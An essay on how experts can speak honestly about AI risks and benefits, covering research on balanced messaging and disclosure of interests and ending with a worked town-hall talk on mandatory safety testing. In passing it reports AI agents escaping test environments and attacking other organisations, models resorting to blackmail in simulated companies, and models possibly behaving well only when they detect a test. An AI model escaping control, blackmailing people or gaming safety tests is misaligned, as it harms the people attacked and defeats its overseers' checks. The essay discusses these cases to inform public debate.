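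Nuclear power is the better guide to AI, because it is a decision for a whole country and the sample's opinions on it were fairly evenly spread. But both persuasive texts argued in favour of something, so nobody in these experiments read a one-sided warning. It's therefore a guess that people who find the idea of AI causing human extinction silly would trust a balanced warning more than an alarming one.

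### What candour costs

*Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Openness about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to accept it but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't make people more willing, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

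Kerr and colleagues found that their balanced text did not make people less willing to get vaccinated, perhaps because it included impressive trial results along with the side effects. The drawbacks of candour seem to depend on what the speaker has to be candid about. An expert on AI screening for breast cancer can tell people nearly everything with little risk to their own interests, but this is harder for a company executive asked about the chance of losing control of future models.

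*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Wegwarth, Hertwig and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthony Fauci, then the US president's chief medical adviser, at first suggested that 60–70% of people would need the vaccine for herd immunity. He later raised the figure in steps to 85%, and explained that his earlier figures had partly reflected what he felt the public would accept. AI experts face the same temptation to adjust their figures for the audience, upward or downward. Someone who privately puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 30% may say 10% to sound reasonable, and someone who puts it at 1% may say 10% to get attention.

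Wegwarth and colleagues surveyed 763 Germans who were hesitant about Covid vaccines. About 35% said that politicians' and scientists' communication had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, 12% said it had made them more open, and the rest hadn't changed. Of those who had become more sceptical, 91% had found the communication incomprehensible, compared with 26% of those who had become more open. Respondents were explaining their own opinions after the fact, and someone who has turned against vaccines has a reason to blame officials. Still, among people who felt that information had been missing, 42% ranked detailed figures on side effects as what they had wanted most.

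The survey also asked people to rank four messages by how trustworthy they seemed.

| Message about the vaccine | Share ranking it most trustworthy |
|---|---|
| Benefit as a relative risk, no harms | 29.0% |
| Benefit and harms, both as absolute risks | 28.3% |
| Benefit as an absolute risk, no harms | 23.6% |
| Benefit as a relative risk, harms as absolute risks | 19.1% |

People chose among four messages, so each would get 25% if they picked at random. Mismatched framing came last, which is encouraging, but the message that said "90% effective" and mentioned no harms did as well as the fully transparent one. So a speaker can't learn whether she was fair by asking the audience whether they trusted her. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, whom Kerr and colleagues cite, distinguishes trust, which is up to the audience, from trustworthiness, which is up to the speaker. Freiberger and Thomas (2023)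 make the practical point in *Be clear, be trustworthy* that a speaker can't expect trust and can only try to deserve it.

Emphasising uncertainty can also go wrong when there is hardly any. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) replaced a clear statement on its website that vaccines and autism are not linked with one emphasising that a link couldn't be excluded. *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026) reports an experiment on the two versions with nearly 3,000 Americans. Readers of the new version thought vaccines riskier, were less willing to have them and trusted the CDC less. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026), the researchers want openness about uncertainty to be proportionate to the evidence. An expert speaking about AI would make the same mistake by saying "We can't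 rule out that AI is useless for finding tumours". The uncertainty behind "We can't rule out extinction" is real, but listeners still need to hear how wide it is.

### Mentioning objections and answering them

How persuasive a balanced message is depends partly on whether it refutes the opposing arguments or only mentions them. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) summarises a 1999 meta-analysis by the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe, who compared one-sided messages with two-sided ones. Across 42 studies, messages that raised opposing arguments and refuted them were more persuasive than messages that ignored them, with a correlation of 0.08. Across 65 studies, messages that only mentioned opposing arguments were less persuasive than one-sided ones, with a correlation of −0.05. Mike Allen had found the same pattern in an earlier meta-analysis.

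A correlation of 0.08 is roughly the difference between persuading 54 people in 100 and persuading 46. AI Impacts' informal poll fits the pattern, since arguments for AI risk seemed to lower people's estimates when presented with objections but no replies.

Presenting objections fairly makes a speaker more persuasive only if she has good replies, so a speaker who wants to persuade will skip the objections she can't answer. To inform her audience, she has to include an objection that troubles her and say that she has no answer. A speaker who expects disaster might have no answer to sceptics who doubt that an AI could actually kill everyone. An optimist might have no answer to the objection that nobody can reliably check whether a model has good aims. The results suggest that such admissions will lose the speaker a little support.

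Other honest habits don't seem to make a message less persuasive. In O'Keefe's reviews, messages were slightly more persuasive when they included an explicit conclusion (a correlation of 0.10), named sources (0.07) or the reasoning behind the conclusion (0.14). An expert who thinks governments should halt AI development therefore gains nothing by pretending to be neutral. She can give the case for and against, say which side she is on and explain why, as the UK Supreme Court expects of doctors who prefer one treatment. Kerr and colleagues suggest testing a message that combines full, balanced information with an open recommendation, which their own experiments didn't do.

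### Trust or support now

There is a serious case for putting persuasion first. A person who refuses a vaccine after reading a candid leaflet may die, however much he trusted it. If a parliament will vote only once on a halt, and a speaker believes the wrong vote could end in extinction, the trust she earns by listing the benefits of AI may come too late to help.

Most decisions about AI need support that lasts after people learn the drawbacks. A halt to AI development would have to last for years, while companies and patients kept describing the harm it did them, and people who had supported it without hearing about that harm would have good reason to feel tricked. Radiologists would have similar reason if an optimist persuaded their hospital to buy a program without mentioning its false alarms, which they would discover once they started using it.

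*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment from November 2020 in which 328 people in Britain imagined a government representative announcing a Covid vaccine. Half read that it was 60% effective and would significantly drive down infections. The others read that it was 50–70% effective, that the data didn't allow a more precise figure, and that it would "hopefully" reduce infections. Both groups trusted the representative equally and were equally willing to have the vaccine. Then everyone learned that the best research put its effectiveness nearer 40%.

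Both groups lost trust and became less willing, but both measures fell about a third of a standard deviation further among people who had heard the confident announcement. The cautious representative had also been wrong, since 40% is outside the range of 50–70%. Admitting uncertainty beforehand did no harm and reduced the losses. The study was small and the announcement imaginary, but speakers who put dates on superintelligence or the end of disease should probably admit their uncertainty too, because many of those dates will turn out to be wrong.

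Trust also matters most with the people a campaigner has yet to persuade, and these are the readers who preferred the balanced texts. If speakers on one side are allowed to leave out whatever hurts their cause, so are speakers on the other, and a listener who knows this has no reason to believe any of them.

### Who gains from warnings and who gains from optimism

In September 2026 many critics answered Jacob Coxon's warning by pointing to the companies' interests. The science writer Philip Ball makes two arguments of this kind in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026). The first, which he takes from Jack Stilgoe of University College London, is that talk of extinction can obscure harms such as fraud and deepfakes, whether or not anyone intends it to. The second is that alarm can help sell AI, because a product that could wipe out civilisation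 must be very powerful. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball adds that the industry has promoted the myth of geniuses whose technology the rest of us can't understand, and now seems to believe it.

He thinks that Coxon and Evan Hubinger, who started the alarm, acted in good faith, and his complaint is about journalists who never asked how Hubinger had arrived at his number. His best evidence is the coverage of OpenAI's escaped agents. Many reports described the model as "going rogue", but the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet, and that staff could have switched it off at any time if they had been paying attention. Describing the model as rogue makes the company look like a victim, when it may be more useful to ask why its security was so poor.

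That shows how an alarming story can help a company, but not that anyone told it for that reason. The limited experiments on whether extinction headlines act as a smokescreen found little sign that they make the public care less about present harms.

Optimism serves companies more directly. Jensen Huang, who dismissed the extinction warnings, sells the chips that AI developers need, so a halt to AI development would badly hurt his business. Ball also criticises Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, for forecasting that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade, a claim he says astonishes people who develop drugs. Ball thinks Keir Starmer's government was "totally in thrall" to hype about what AI would do for the economy. None of this shows that Huang or Hassabis is insincere, since people who doubted that AI would do much good would be unlikely to spend their careers on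 it.

Defenders of the warnings reply that people who leave AI companies gain little by speaking out. Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 so that he could talk more freely about the dangers, and Coxon gave up a job at one of the most successful companies in the field. A warning that led to a halt would also be a poor way to sell AI. The first argument doesn't apply to Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, but publicly saying that his employer has no plan for aligning superintelligence is unlikely to promote the company.

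The reply has limits. Leaving a company can bring attention, invitations and book contracts, and a former employee may still own shares. Executives are also in a different position from researchers, since they can warn of the danger, keep building and ask for rules that only large companies could afford to follow. The main limit is that the reply shows only the sincerity of the people who leave, who may still be wrong, as sincere people often are.

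### Why motive doesn't settle the question

A speaker who gains from warning people about AI may still be right, so listeners should look at the evidence. Her motives hardly matter if she offers evidence they can check, but they do matter when she asks people to take her word for it, as people who estimate the risk of human extinction from AI mostly do.

An expert's motive for warning of a danger can weaken her warning as evidence, but it doesn't make the warning evidence of safety. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that some danger is real (all figures here are invented). An expert with nothing to gain would warn about it 80% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it weren't. Her warning is four times as likely if the danger is real, so hearing it should raise his estimate to about 31%. A salesman who would give the warning 90% of the time whether or not the danger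 is real provides no evidence, so the estimate should stay at 10%.

Now take an employee who would lose her job by speaking out, and who would therefore warn people only 30% of the time if the danger were real and 3% of the time if it weren't. Her warning should raise the estimate to about 53%, which is why people pay attention to insiders who resign. But the 3% is right only if she can tell a real danger from a false one. If she is so convinced that she would resign and warn people whether or not the danger is real, her warning is no more informative than the salesman's, even though she is honest. A researcher at an AI company may know a good deal about whether its models break out of tests, but not much more than other informed people about whether a future model would kill everyone.

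The charge of self-interest also doesn't help a listener choose between warnings and optimism. If warnings help the companies by making AI sound powerful, and optimism helps them by making it sound useful, then a listener who discounts whatever suits the industry has to discount both.

Speakers have social and professional interests as well as financial ones. Talking Points Memo's *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators* describes a RAND Corporation report on existential risk whose footnotes led overwhelmingly to a small group of thinkers, including Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the institutes around them. The writer distrusts their values and reasoning, but accepts that the risks may be real and admits not knowing who the reliable narrators are. People in such a circle may find it very hard to change their minds, even if they earn nothing from their warnings, because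 their friends, employers and reputations are all on one side. The same is true of people who have spent years dismissing the danger in public.

### When disclosure backfires

Experiments suggest that the usual remedy, disclosing the interest so that the audience can allow for it, works worse than it sounds. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people guessed an amount, such as the value of the coins in a jar, with help from an adviser who earned more if the guess was too high. When advisers disclosed this incentive, listeners didn't discount the advice enough, and the advisers exaggerated more.

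In an invented example, a jar holds £10. An adviser with an undisclosed interest says it holds £12, and the listener believes him. If the adviser discloses his interest, he says £15, and the listener, now wary, takes off £2 and guesses £13. The listener acted on an honest warning, but his guess is £3 too high instead of £2.

Cain and his colleagues proposed two reasons why advisers exaggerate after disclosing a conflict of interest, and tested them in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011). One is moral licensing, in which an adviser who has warned people feels less obliged to hold back. The other is strategic exaggeration, in which an adviser expects people to discount his advice and exaggerates to compensate. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also find that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse, but that it may be unnecessary when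 advisers compete for clients.

Later experiments were kinder to disclosure. It reduced bias when listeners found out how good the advice had been and advisers had reputations to protect, when listeners could punish bad advisers, and when advisers worked under a norm of putting clients first. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that those experiments made lying unrealistically easy to spot. Advisers often knew the true range and gave a figure outside it, so the listeners were learning that the adviser lied, not just that he might be biased. In real life most conflicted doctors believe their own advice. (Cain is defending his own earlier work here, though the objection seems sound.)

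Talks about AI are closer to the experiments in which disclosure backfired. Nobody can prove that someone lied when they put the chance of extinction at 10% or 0.1%, and nearly everyone who gives such an estimate believes it. Reputation might keep speakers honest about claims that can be checked soon, such as what a model will be able to do next year.

Disclosing an interest can have the perverse effect of pressuring people to follow the advice, though this probably matters less in a lecture hall. Cain and Banker describe experiments in which people felt this pressure because rejecting the advice would look like an accusation. The pressure fell when they could ignore the advice in private, as members of a large audience can.

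### What an AI speaker should disclose

A speaker should still disclose her interests. If the audience finds out later, it will have more to hold against her, and she shouldn't omit a fact that would change how much a reasonable listener relies on her. She should also say which way an interest pushes her, since "I work in the industry" leaves people to guess.

She should disclose:

- who employs her and who paid for the talk
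- any shares, consulting fees, grants or book sales that depend on how people see AI
- the institutes, campaigns or movements she belongs to
- the policy she favours, and any value judgment it depends on

A company researcher might say, "I work for a company that builds these systems, and I own shares in it. A halt would cost me a lot of money, so check what I say about it against someone who has no money at stake." A campaigner might say, "My salary comes from a foundation that wants stricter rules, and I've argued for a halt for six years. I'd be embarrassed to find out I was wrong." Each disclosure takes at most fifteen seconds, and people usually forget to make the campaigner's kind.

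Experts also help readers judge a particular result when they say how an interest could have affected it. METR's reviewers did this when they disclosed that Anthropic could veto their review of its risk assessment.

Cain and Banker worry most that people will treat disclosure as a substitute for removing the conflict. Some speakers can remove it by selling their shares or turning down the fee. A company researcher can't remove hers while she works there, but she can settle on her figures before she writes her disclosure, so that she isn't tempted to raise them to make up for it. She can then ask someone with the opposite interest to review her slides. Ball could presumably review the slides of a speaker who expects extinction, and a drug developer could review those of a speaker who promises the end of disease.

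## Current practice and a worked twenty-minute talk

A speaker who has chosen her figures and declared her interests still has to decide how to arrange the talk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written at length about both the benefits and the dangers of AI, mostly in separate essays.

### Separate essays for benefits and risks

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes what powerful AI could do for health, poverty, peace and work "if everything goes right". By powerful AI he means millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, which he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He covers the five to ten years after such a system arrives, and says his guesses could easily be wrong.

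He usually talks about risks because he thinks market forces will bring many of the benefits anyway, whereas people's choices can greatly change the risks. He also thinks that companies that praise AI can sound like propagandists and that a science-fiction tone makes people take the subject less seriously, and he dislikes leaders who talk like prophets. But he thinks fear isn't enough to motivate people and that they also need hope.

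Most of these reasons are about motivating people or about how a company looks, not about what listeners need to know. The best one, that the benefits will mostly come anyway, no longer applies once somebody proposes to slow AI down, because people deciding whether to support a slowdown need to hear which benefits it would delay.

In January 2026 he turned to the dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which covers uncontrolled AI, terrorism, dictatorship, economic disruption and the side effects of very fast change. He wanted to avoid "doomerism", by which he means thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way, and to keep government action as limited as possible. He says nothing in the essay is meant to communicate "certainty or even likelihood". But he also writes that powerful AI has a very strong chance of arriving within a few years and that humanity's odds are good, and both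 are statements of likelihood. He has elsewhere put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%, which some readers wouldn't call good odds.

Both essays state their scope, and the January one begins by pointing readers to the other. Someone who reads both is well served. But one of them alone is 20,000 words long (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*) and would take more than two hours to read aloud. Most people will see only a headline or a quotation, which is unlikely to mention the scope.

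In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) presents both benefits and risks in the opening paragraphs. He writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A shorter paragraph lists the risks of loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. He then argues for slowing down because AI is increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He worries that within 6–12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet.

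In January he had called stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would carry on. But he had also written that stronger evidence of concrete danger might justify much more drastic action, so he had told readers in advance what could change his mind. He changed it when he thought that evidence had appeared. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't resolve his earlier worry about other countries, which he leaves to the last step of his plan, international coordination.

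His opening paragraph also contains the strongest objection to his proposal. He hopes that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two", but if AI could cure most major diseases within ten years, that delay would be a long wait for people who are ill now.

An audience would also want to know how a slowdown would affect Amodei. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. A slowdown might hurt the leading company most, or it might protect its lead. Amodei says that companies could slow down without giving up commercial advantage if they coordinated.

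### Advice for people who warn about AI

The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* gives six pieces of advice. People should start from shared values, avoid jargon, stay close to real incidents, speak from their own experience rather than a script, listen first, and leave others with some hope. It also recommends admitting uncertainty. This advice would improve many conversations about AI.

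The advice barely covers benefits. That suits a guide to discussing risks, as long as the conversation is about what could go wrong. But the guide also suggests telling people that they can write to their representatives and vote on the issue, and those decisions also depend on what people might lose under a restriction.

Two of the suggestions could also mislead people. One is to replace "existential risk" with "human extinction", which is plainer but leaves out a permanent loss of human power. The other is to mention AIs "blackmailing humans" as a real incident, when this seems to refer to Anthropic's tests in simulated companies.

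The Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm also signed a September letter to the Senate asking for mandatory, independent audits of AI models (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). A speaker who works with the organisation should mention this before talking about testing.

### A guide that leads with benefits

Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026) is a guide for organisations that want the British public to support AI. Teneo, a consultancy that advises companies on communications, surveyed 2,004 adults. Some read one of five short arguments for AI, and the rest read none. The table shows how many in each group then supported the increasing use of AI in the UK.

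| Argument | Support |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| AI will make Britain a global success | 48% |
| AI can make everyone better off | 46% |
| AI will revolutionise public services | 56% |
| AI will transform everyday life | 52% |
| AI can be safe and responsible | 45% |

Only the group that read the argument about public services gave a result significantly different from that of the group that read nothing. Teneo concludes that advocates should talk about shorter waits in the National Health Service. But each group had only about 330 people, so the survey can't show that this argument is better than the one about everyday life. Readers rated the reassuring argument among the most believable and relevant, but it didn't increase support at all.

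Teneo tells its readers plainly that the subject is persuasion, but members of the public who read the winning argument aren't told that it was chosen to persuade them. The argument includes a promise that AI will support faster diagnosis, but it has no estimate of how much faster and no mention of missed tumours or false alarms.

Teneo also surveyed 502 British technology professionals, and 66% agreed that people would be more worried about AI if they understood what it could do. If they're right, a campaign that explained AI well could reduce support for it. Teneo calls the finding ominous, but a speaker who wants to inform her audience would have to accept that possibility.

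### Danger and risk in the same week

Parra-Orlandoni (2026), in *On Danger, Risk, and the Space Between*, noticed that Anthropic used two vocabularies within six days. Amodei warned of "catastrophic damage" in his September essay. The company then used the ordinary language of testing and safeguards to announce that it would bring in outside evaluators.

She argues that people who talk about danger have in mind events that must never happen and someone to blame if they do, and that such talk can justify emergency powers. People who talk about risk have in mind probabilities and routine procedures such as audits. So a dashboard won't satisfy someone who fears a catastrophe, and an auditor may hear a warning of catastrophe as prophecy.

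Either vocabulary can also fail on its own. During the pandemic, American governors quickly gained broad emergency powers, but it took months to work out details such as which businesses were essential. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks had detailed models of their own risks, but no regulator was responsible for the risks that built up between banks.

Anthropic's announcement was consistent with Amodei's essay, which had proposed these evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the partnership carries out that commitment, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. But the announcement gives little hint that the chief executive feared an attack on the whole internet, and the opening of the essay doesn't mention that nobody had yet set standards for what the evaluators may see or settled how to pay for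 them.

A speaker should say what she fears, then who would check for it and what they could do if they found it.

### A talk about mandatory testing

Suppose a university researcher has twenty minutes to speak in an American town hall in December 2026. Her title is "Should the law require safety tests for the most advanced AI?" She supports such a law. (The speaker and her grant are invented.)

She chose that question because the broader one is nearly settled. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports a poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. Companies are asking for rules too. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants testing protocols and independent assessment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists testing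 and auditing among five principles for a law.

People who support testing AI disagree about what it should involve, so a listener who agrees that "AI should be tested" still has to decide what kind of testing to support. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that a draft bill Anthropic circulated is much weaker than a leading proposal in Congress and might even make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

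*Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature* calls the goal "inform people about AI risk" too vague and recommends one such as motivating people to choose certain careers. That goal is clearer, but it replaces informing with persuading. The researcher wants people to leave able to say which kind of testing they prefer and to give the best argument against their choice.

**Purpose and interests (1 minute).** "I'm here to help you decide whether the law should require safety tests for the most advanced AI. I think it should, and I'll also give you the best arguments against it. My research grant comes from a foundation that wants stricter rules, so check what I say with someone who doesn't have that kind of funding." She says this first so that listeners can take her view into account from the start.

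**What the audience can decide (4 minutes).** "You have three main choices. Companies can keep choosing their own testers. The law can make them use independent testers. Or the government can do the testing itself and block models that fail." She explains this before giving any evidence, because people can't tell which facts matter until they know what they are deciding.

She also has to describe the first choice fairly, since outside testing already exists. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company has started giving a team from METR the kind of access employees have, and that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the other groups object in their letter that voluntary testing goes only as far as the companies allow.

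**A measured benefit and a measured harm (2 minutes).** "In a Swedish trial, AI helped doctors find about one more breast cancer for every 1,000 women screened. In American payroll records, the jobs most exposed to AI now have about 120 fewer young workers, for every 1,000 they had in 2022, than if they had grown like other jobs. We don't know how much of that gap AI caused. A law on testing advanced models probably wouldn't change either number much."

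Both figures are absolute and have the same denominator. She gives them only two minutes because they hardly affect the decision. She includes them because otherwise the audience would hear only about catastrophes and miracles, and because they show what evidence based on actual counts looks like.

**The extreme harm and the extreme benefit (4 minutes).** "The worst outcome people warn about is that AI kills everyone. In 2022, skilled forecasters put the chance of that by 2100 at under half a per cent. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts it at more than 10% within ten years."

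"The best outcome is that AI cures most diseases. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says that could happen in five to ten years. He didn't say how likely it is, his company sells AI, and similar forecasts have astonished people who develop drugs. His forecast and their reaction are both judgments. The same abilities would produce both the cures and the danger, so believing in the cures is no reason to stop worrying about the danger."

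She includes the last sentence because people who hear good news about a technology tend to think it is safer. She names the source of each estimate and says what is missing from the optimistic estimate, so that she doesn't demand more evidence for the disaster than for the cures.

She might add that the estimates aren't fixed. Amodei objects in his November essay to treating AI like "a set of grim cosmic dice", because the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern it. That is a reasonable point, though it also suits his company, which says it builds AI carefully. Ideally, the audience would hear one estimate with the law and one without it. Since forecasters rarely give both, she has to spend more time on whether testing would work.

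**What experts dispute (6 minutes).** "Nobody knows how good these tests are. Suppose companies build 1,000 advanced models and ten are dangerous. A test that catches six of the ten would let four through, and it might also stop 50 safe models by mistake. If models learn to behave well whenever they detect a test, it might catch only one of the ten, and then passing would be almost no evidence that a model is safe." She says these numbers are invented and puts them on a slide.

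| Per 1,000 models | Better test | Worse test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models stopped | 6 | 1 |
| Dangerous models that pass | 4 | 9 |
| Safe models stopped by mistake | 50 | 50 |
| Dangerous models per 1,000 that pass | about 4 | about 9 |

Without a test, 10 in every 1,000 models would be dangerous, so the better test cuts the figure by more than half and the worse one hardly changes it. She spends the most time on this part because someone who accepts everything she says about extinction could still reasonably oppose a law that relies on the worse test. METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods show that the problem is real.

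She should use the rest of the six minutes for the drawbacks of the tests. They could delay a useful medical model along with a dangerous one, and large companies can afford them more easily than small ones. Developers in other countries might not have to take them. She should admit that she has no good answer to the last point.

**What would change her mind (2 minutes).** "I'd stop supporting this law if, after three years, the tests had delayed dozens of useful models and missed most of the faulty ones that researchers planted to check the testers. I'd want a much stronger law if a model passed and its agents then escaped and did serious harm." She needs the planted models because testers who find no faults might be testing safe models or might be bad at their job.

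**What listeners can do (1 minute).** "If you've made up your mind, write to your representative and say who you think should do the testing. If you haven't, read someone who disagrees with me. There's a list on the table." This part is short because she has already explained the choices, and telling people where to write helps them more than another warning.

### Two passages rewritten

The researcher's first draft included a passage that alarmed too much.

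"AI is already blackmailing people. Experts say there's a 10% chance it will kill us all by 2030, and only mandatory testing can stop it."

She rewrote this passage because it left out that the blackmail happened in simulated companies, a fact that would change the listener's answer. It also attributed one person's estimate to "experts" and shortened his ten years to about three. The ending promised far more than any test could do.

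"Some models resorted to blackmail in tests set in made-up companies, where researchers had deliberately limited the models' harmless options. One senior researcher at Anthropic puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, but many informed people put it far lower. Testing might catch some dangerous models but won't catch them all."

A colleague who opposed the law suggested a calmer passage, which reassured too much.

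"Every technology has risks, but independent experts have checked the leading models and found that the danger is low. There's no evidence that AI could escape human control, so a testing law would only delay the cures."

The opening mentions risks but not how large they are. In referring to independent experts, the colleague gives METR's conclusion without its doubts about the method, and treats a review of one company's models as if it covered "the leading models". The claim of "no evidence" is out of date. The colleague also treats the cures as certain and assumes the law would achieve nothing but delay. The researcher's version is longer.

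"Outside reviewers thought the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models up to July was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. The reviewers weren't confident that the company's methods would have caught a higher risk. This year, agents from two companies got out of test environments and hacked other organisations. A testing law might delay useful models, and nobody knows by how much."

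Both rewrites are less exciting than the originals, and she would probably need to cut something else to fit them in.

### The same talk for doctors and legislators

The division of time changes with the decision.

| Part of the talk | General audience | Doctors choosing a diagnostic tool | Legislators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and interests | 1 min | 1 min | 1 min |
| What they can decide | 4 min | 2 min | 6 min |
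| Measured benefits and harms | 2 min | 8 min | 1 min |
| Extreme harm and benefit | 4 min | none | 3 min |
| What experts dispute | 6 min | 6 min | 7 min |
| What would change the speaker's mind | 2 min | 3 min | 2 min |
| What listeners can do | 1 min | none | none |

Doctors choosing a program to read scans mostly need to know its measured benefits and harms, and whether the people in the trial resembled their own patients. In the last three minutes, the speaker can say which results from a trial at the doctors' own hospital should make them stop using the program.

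She leaves out extinction risk because buying the program hardly affects it. So that the doctors don't take her silence as reassurance about AI in general, she says in the first minute, "I'm only talking about this program today. Whether more advanced AI is dangerous is a separate question, and experts disagree about it."

Legislators have to choose between actual bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that are before Congress or in draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

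| Bill | Who would test | What is different about it |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the regulator could limit how fast their abilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before each release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

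Legislators need more time on the options than a town hall audience does, and they can take home a short brief with the technical details in an appendix. They probably don't need to hear that the public is worried. The speaker keeps three minutes for the extreme outcomes because these bills exist mainly to prevent the worst of them, and legislators should hear what people might lose through a delay.

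She should also compare the SAFE AI Act's timetable with forecasts of AI progress. Most of the act would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately. In September 2026 Amodei thought that agents capable of taking over the internet might be 6–12 months away. If he is right, the emergency power is the only part of the act that could be ready in time, and legislators would need to ask who would warn the Secretary to use it.
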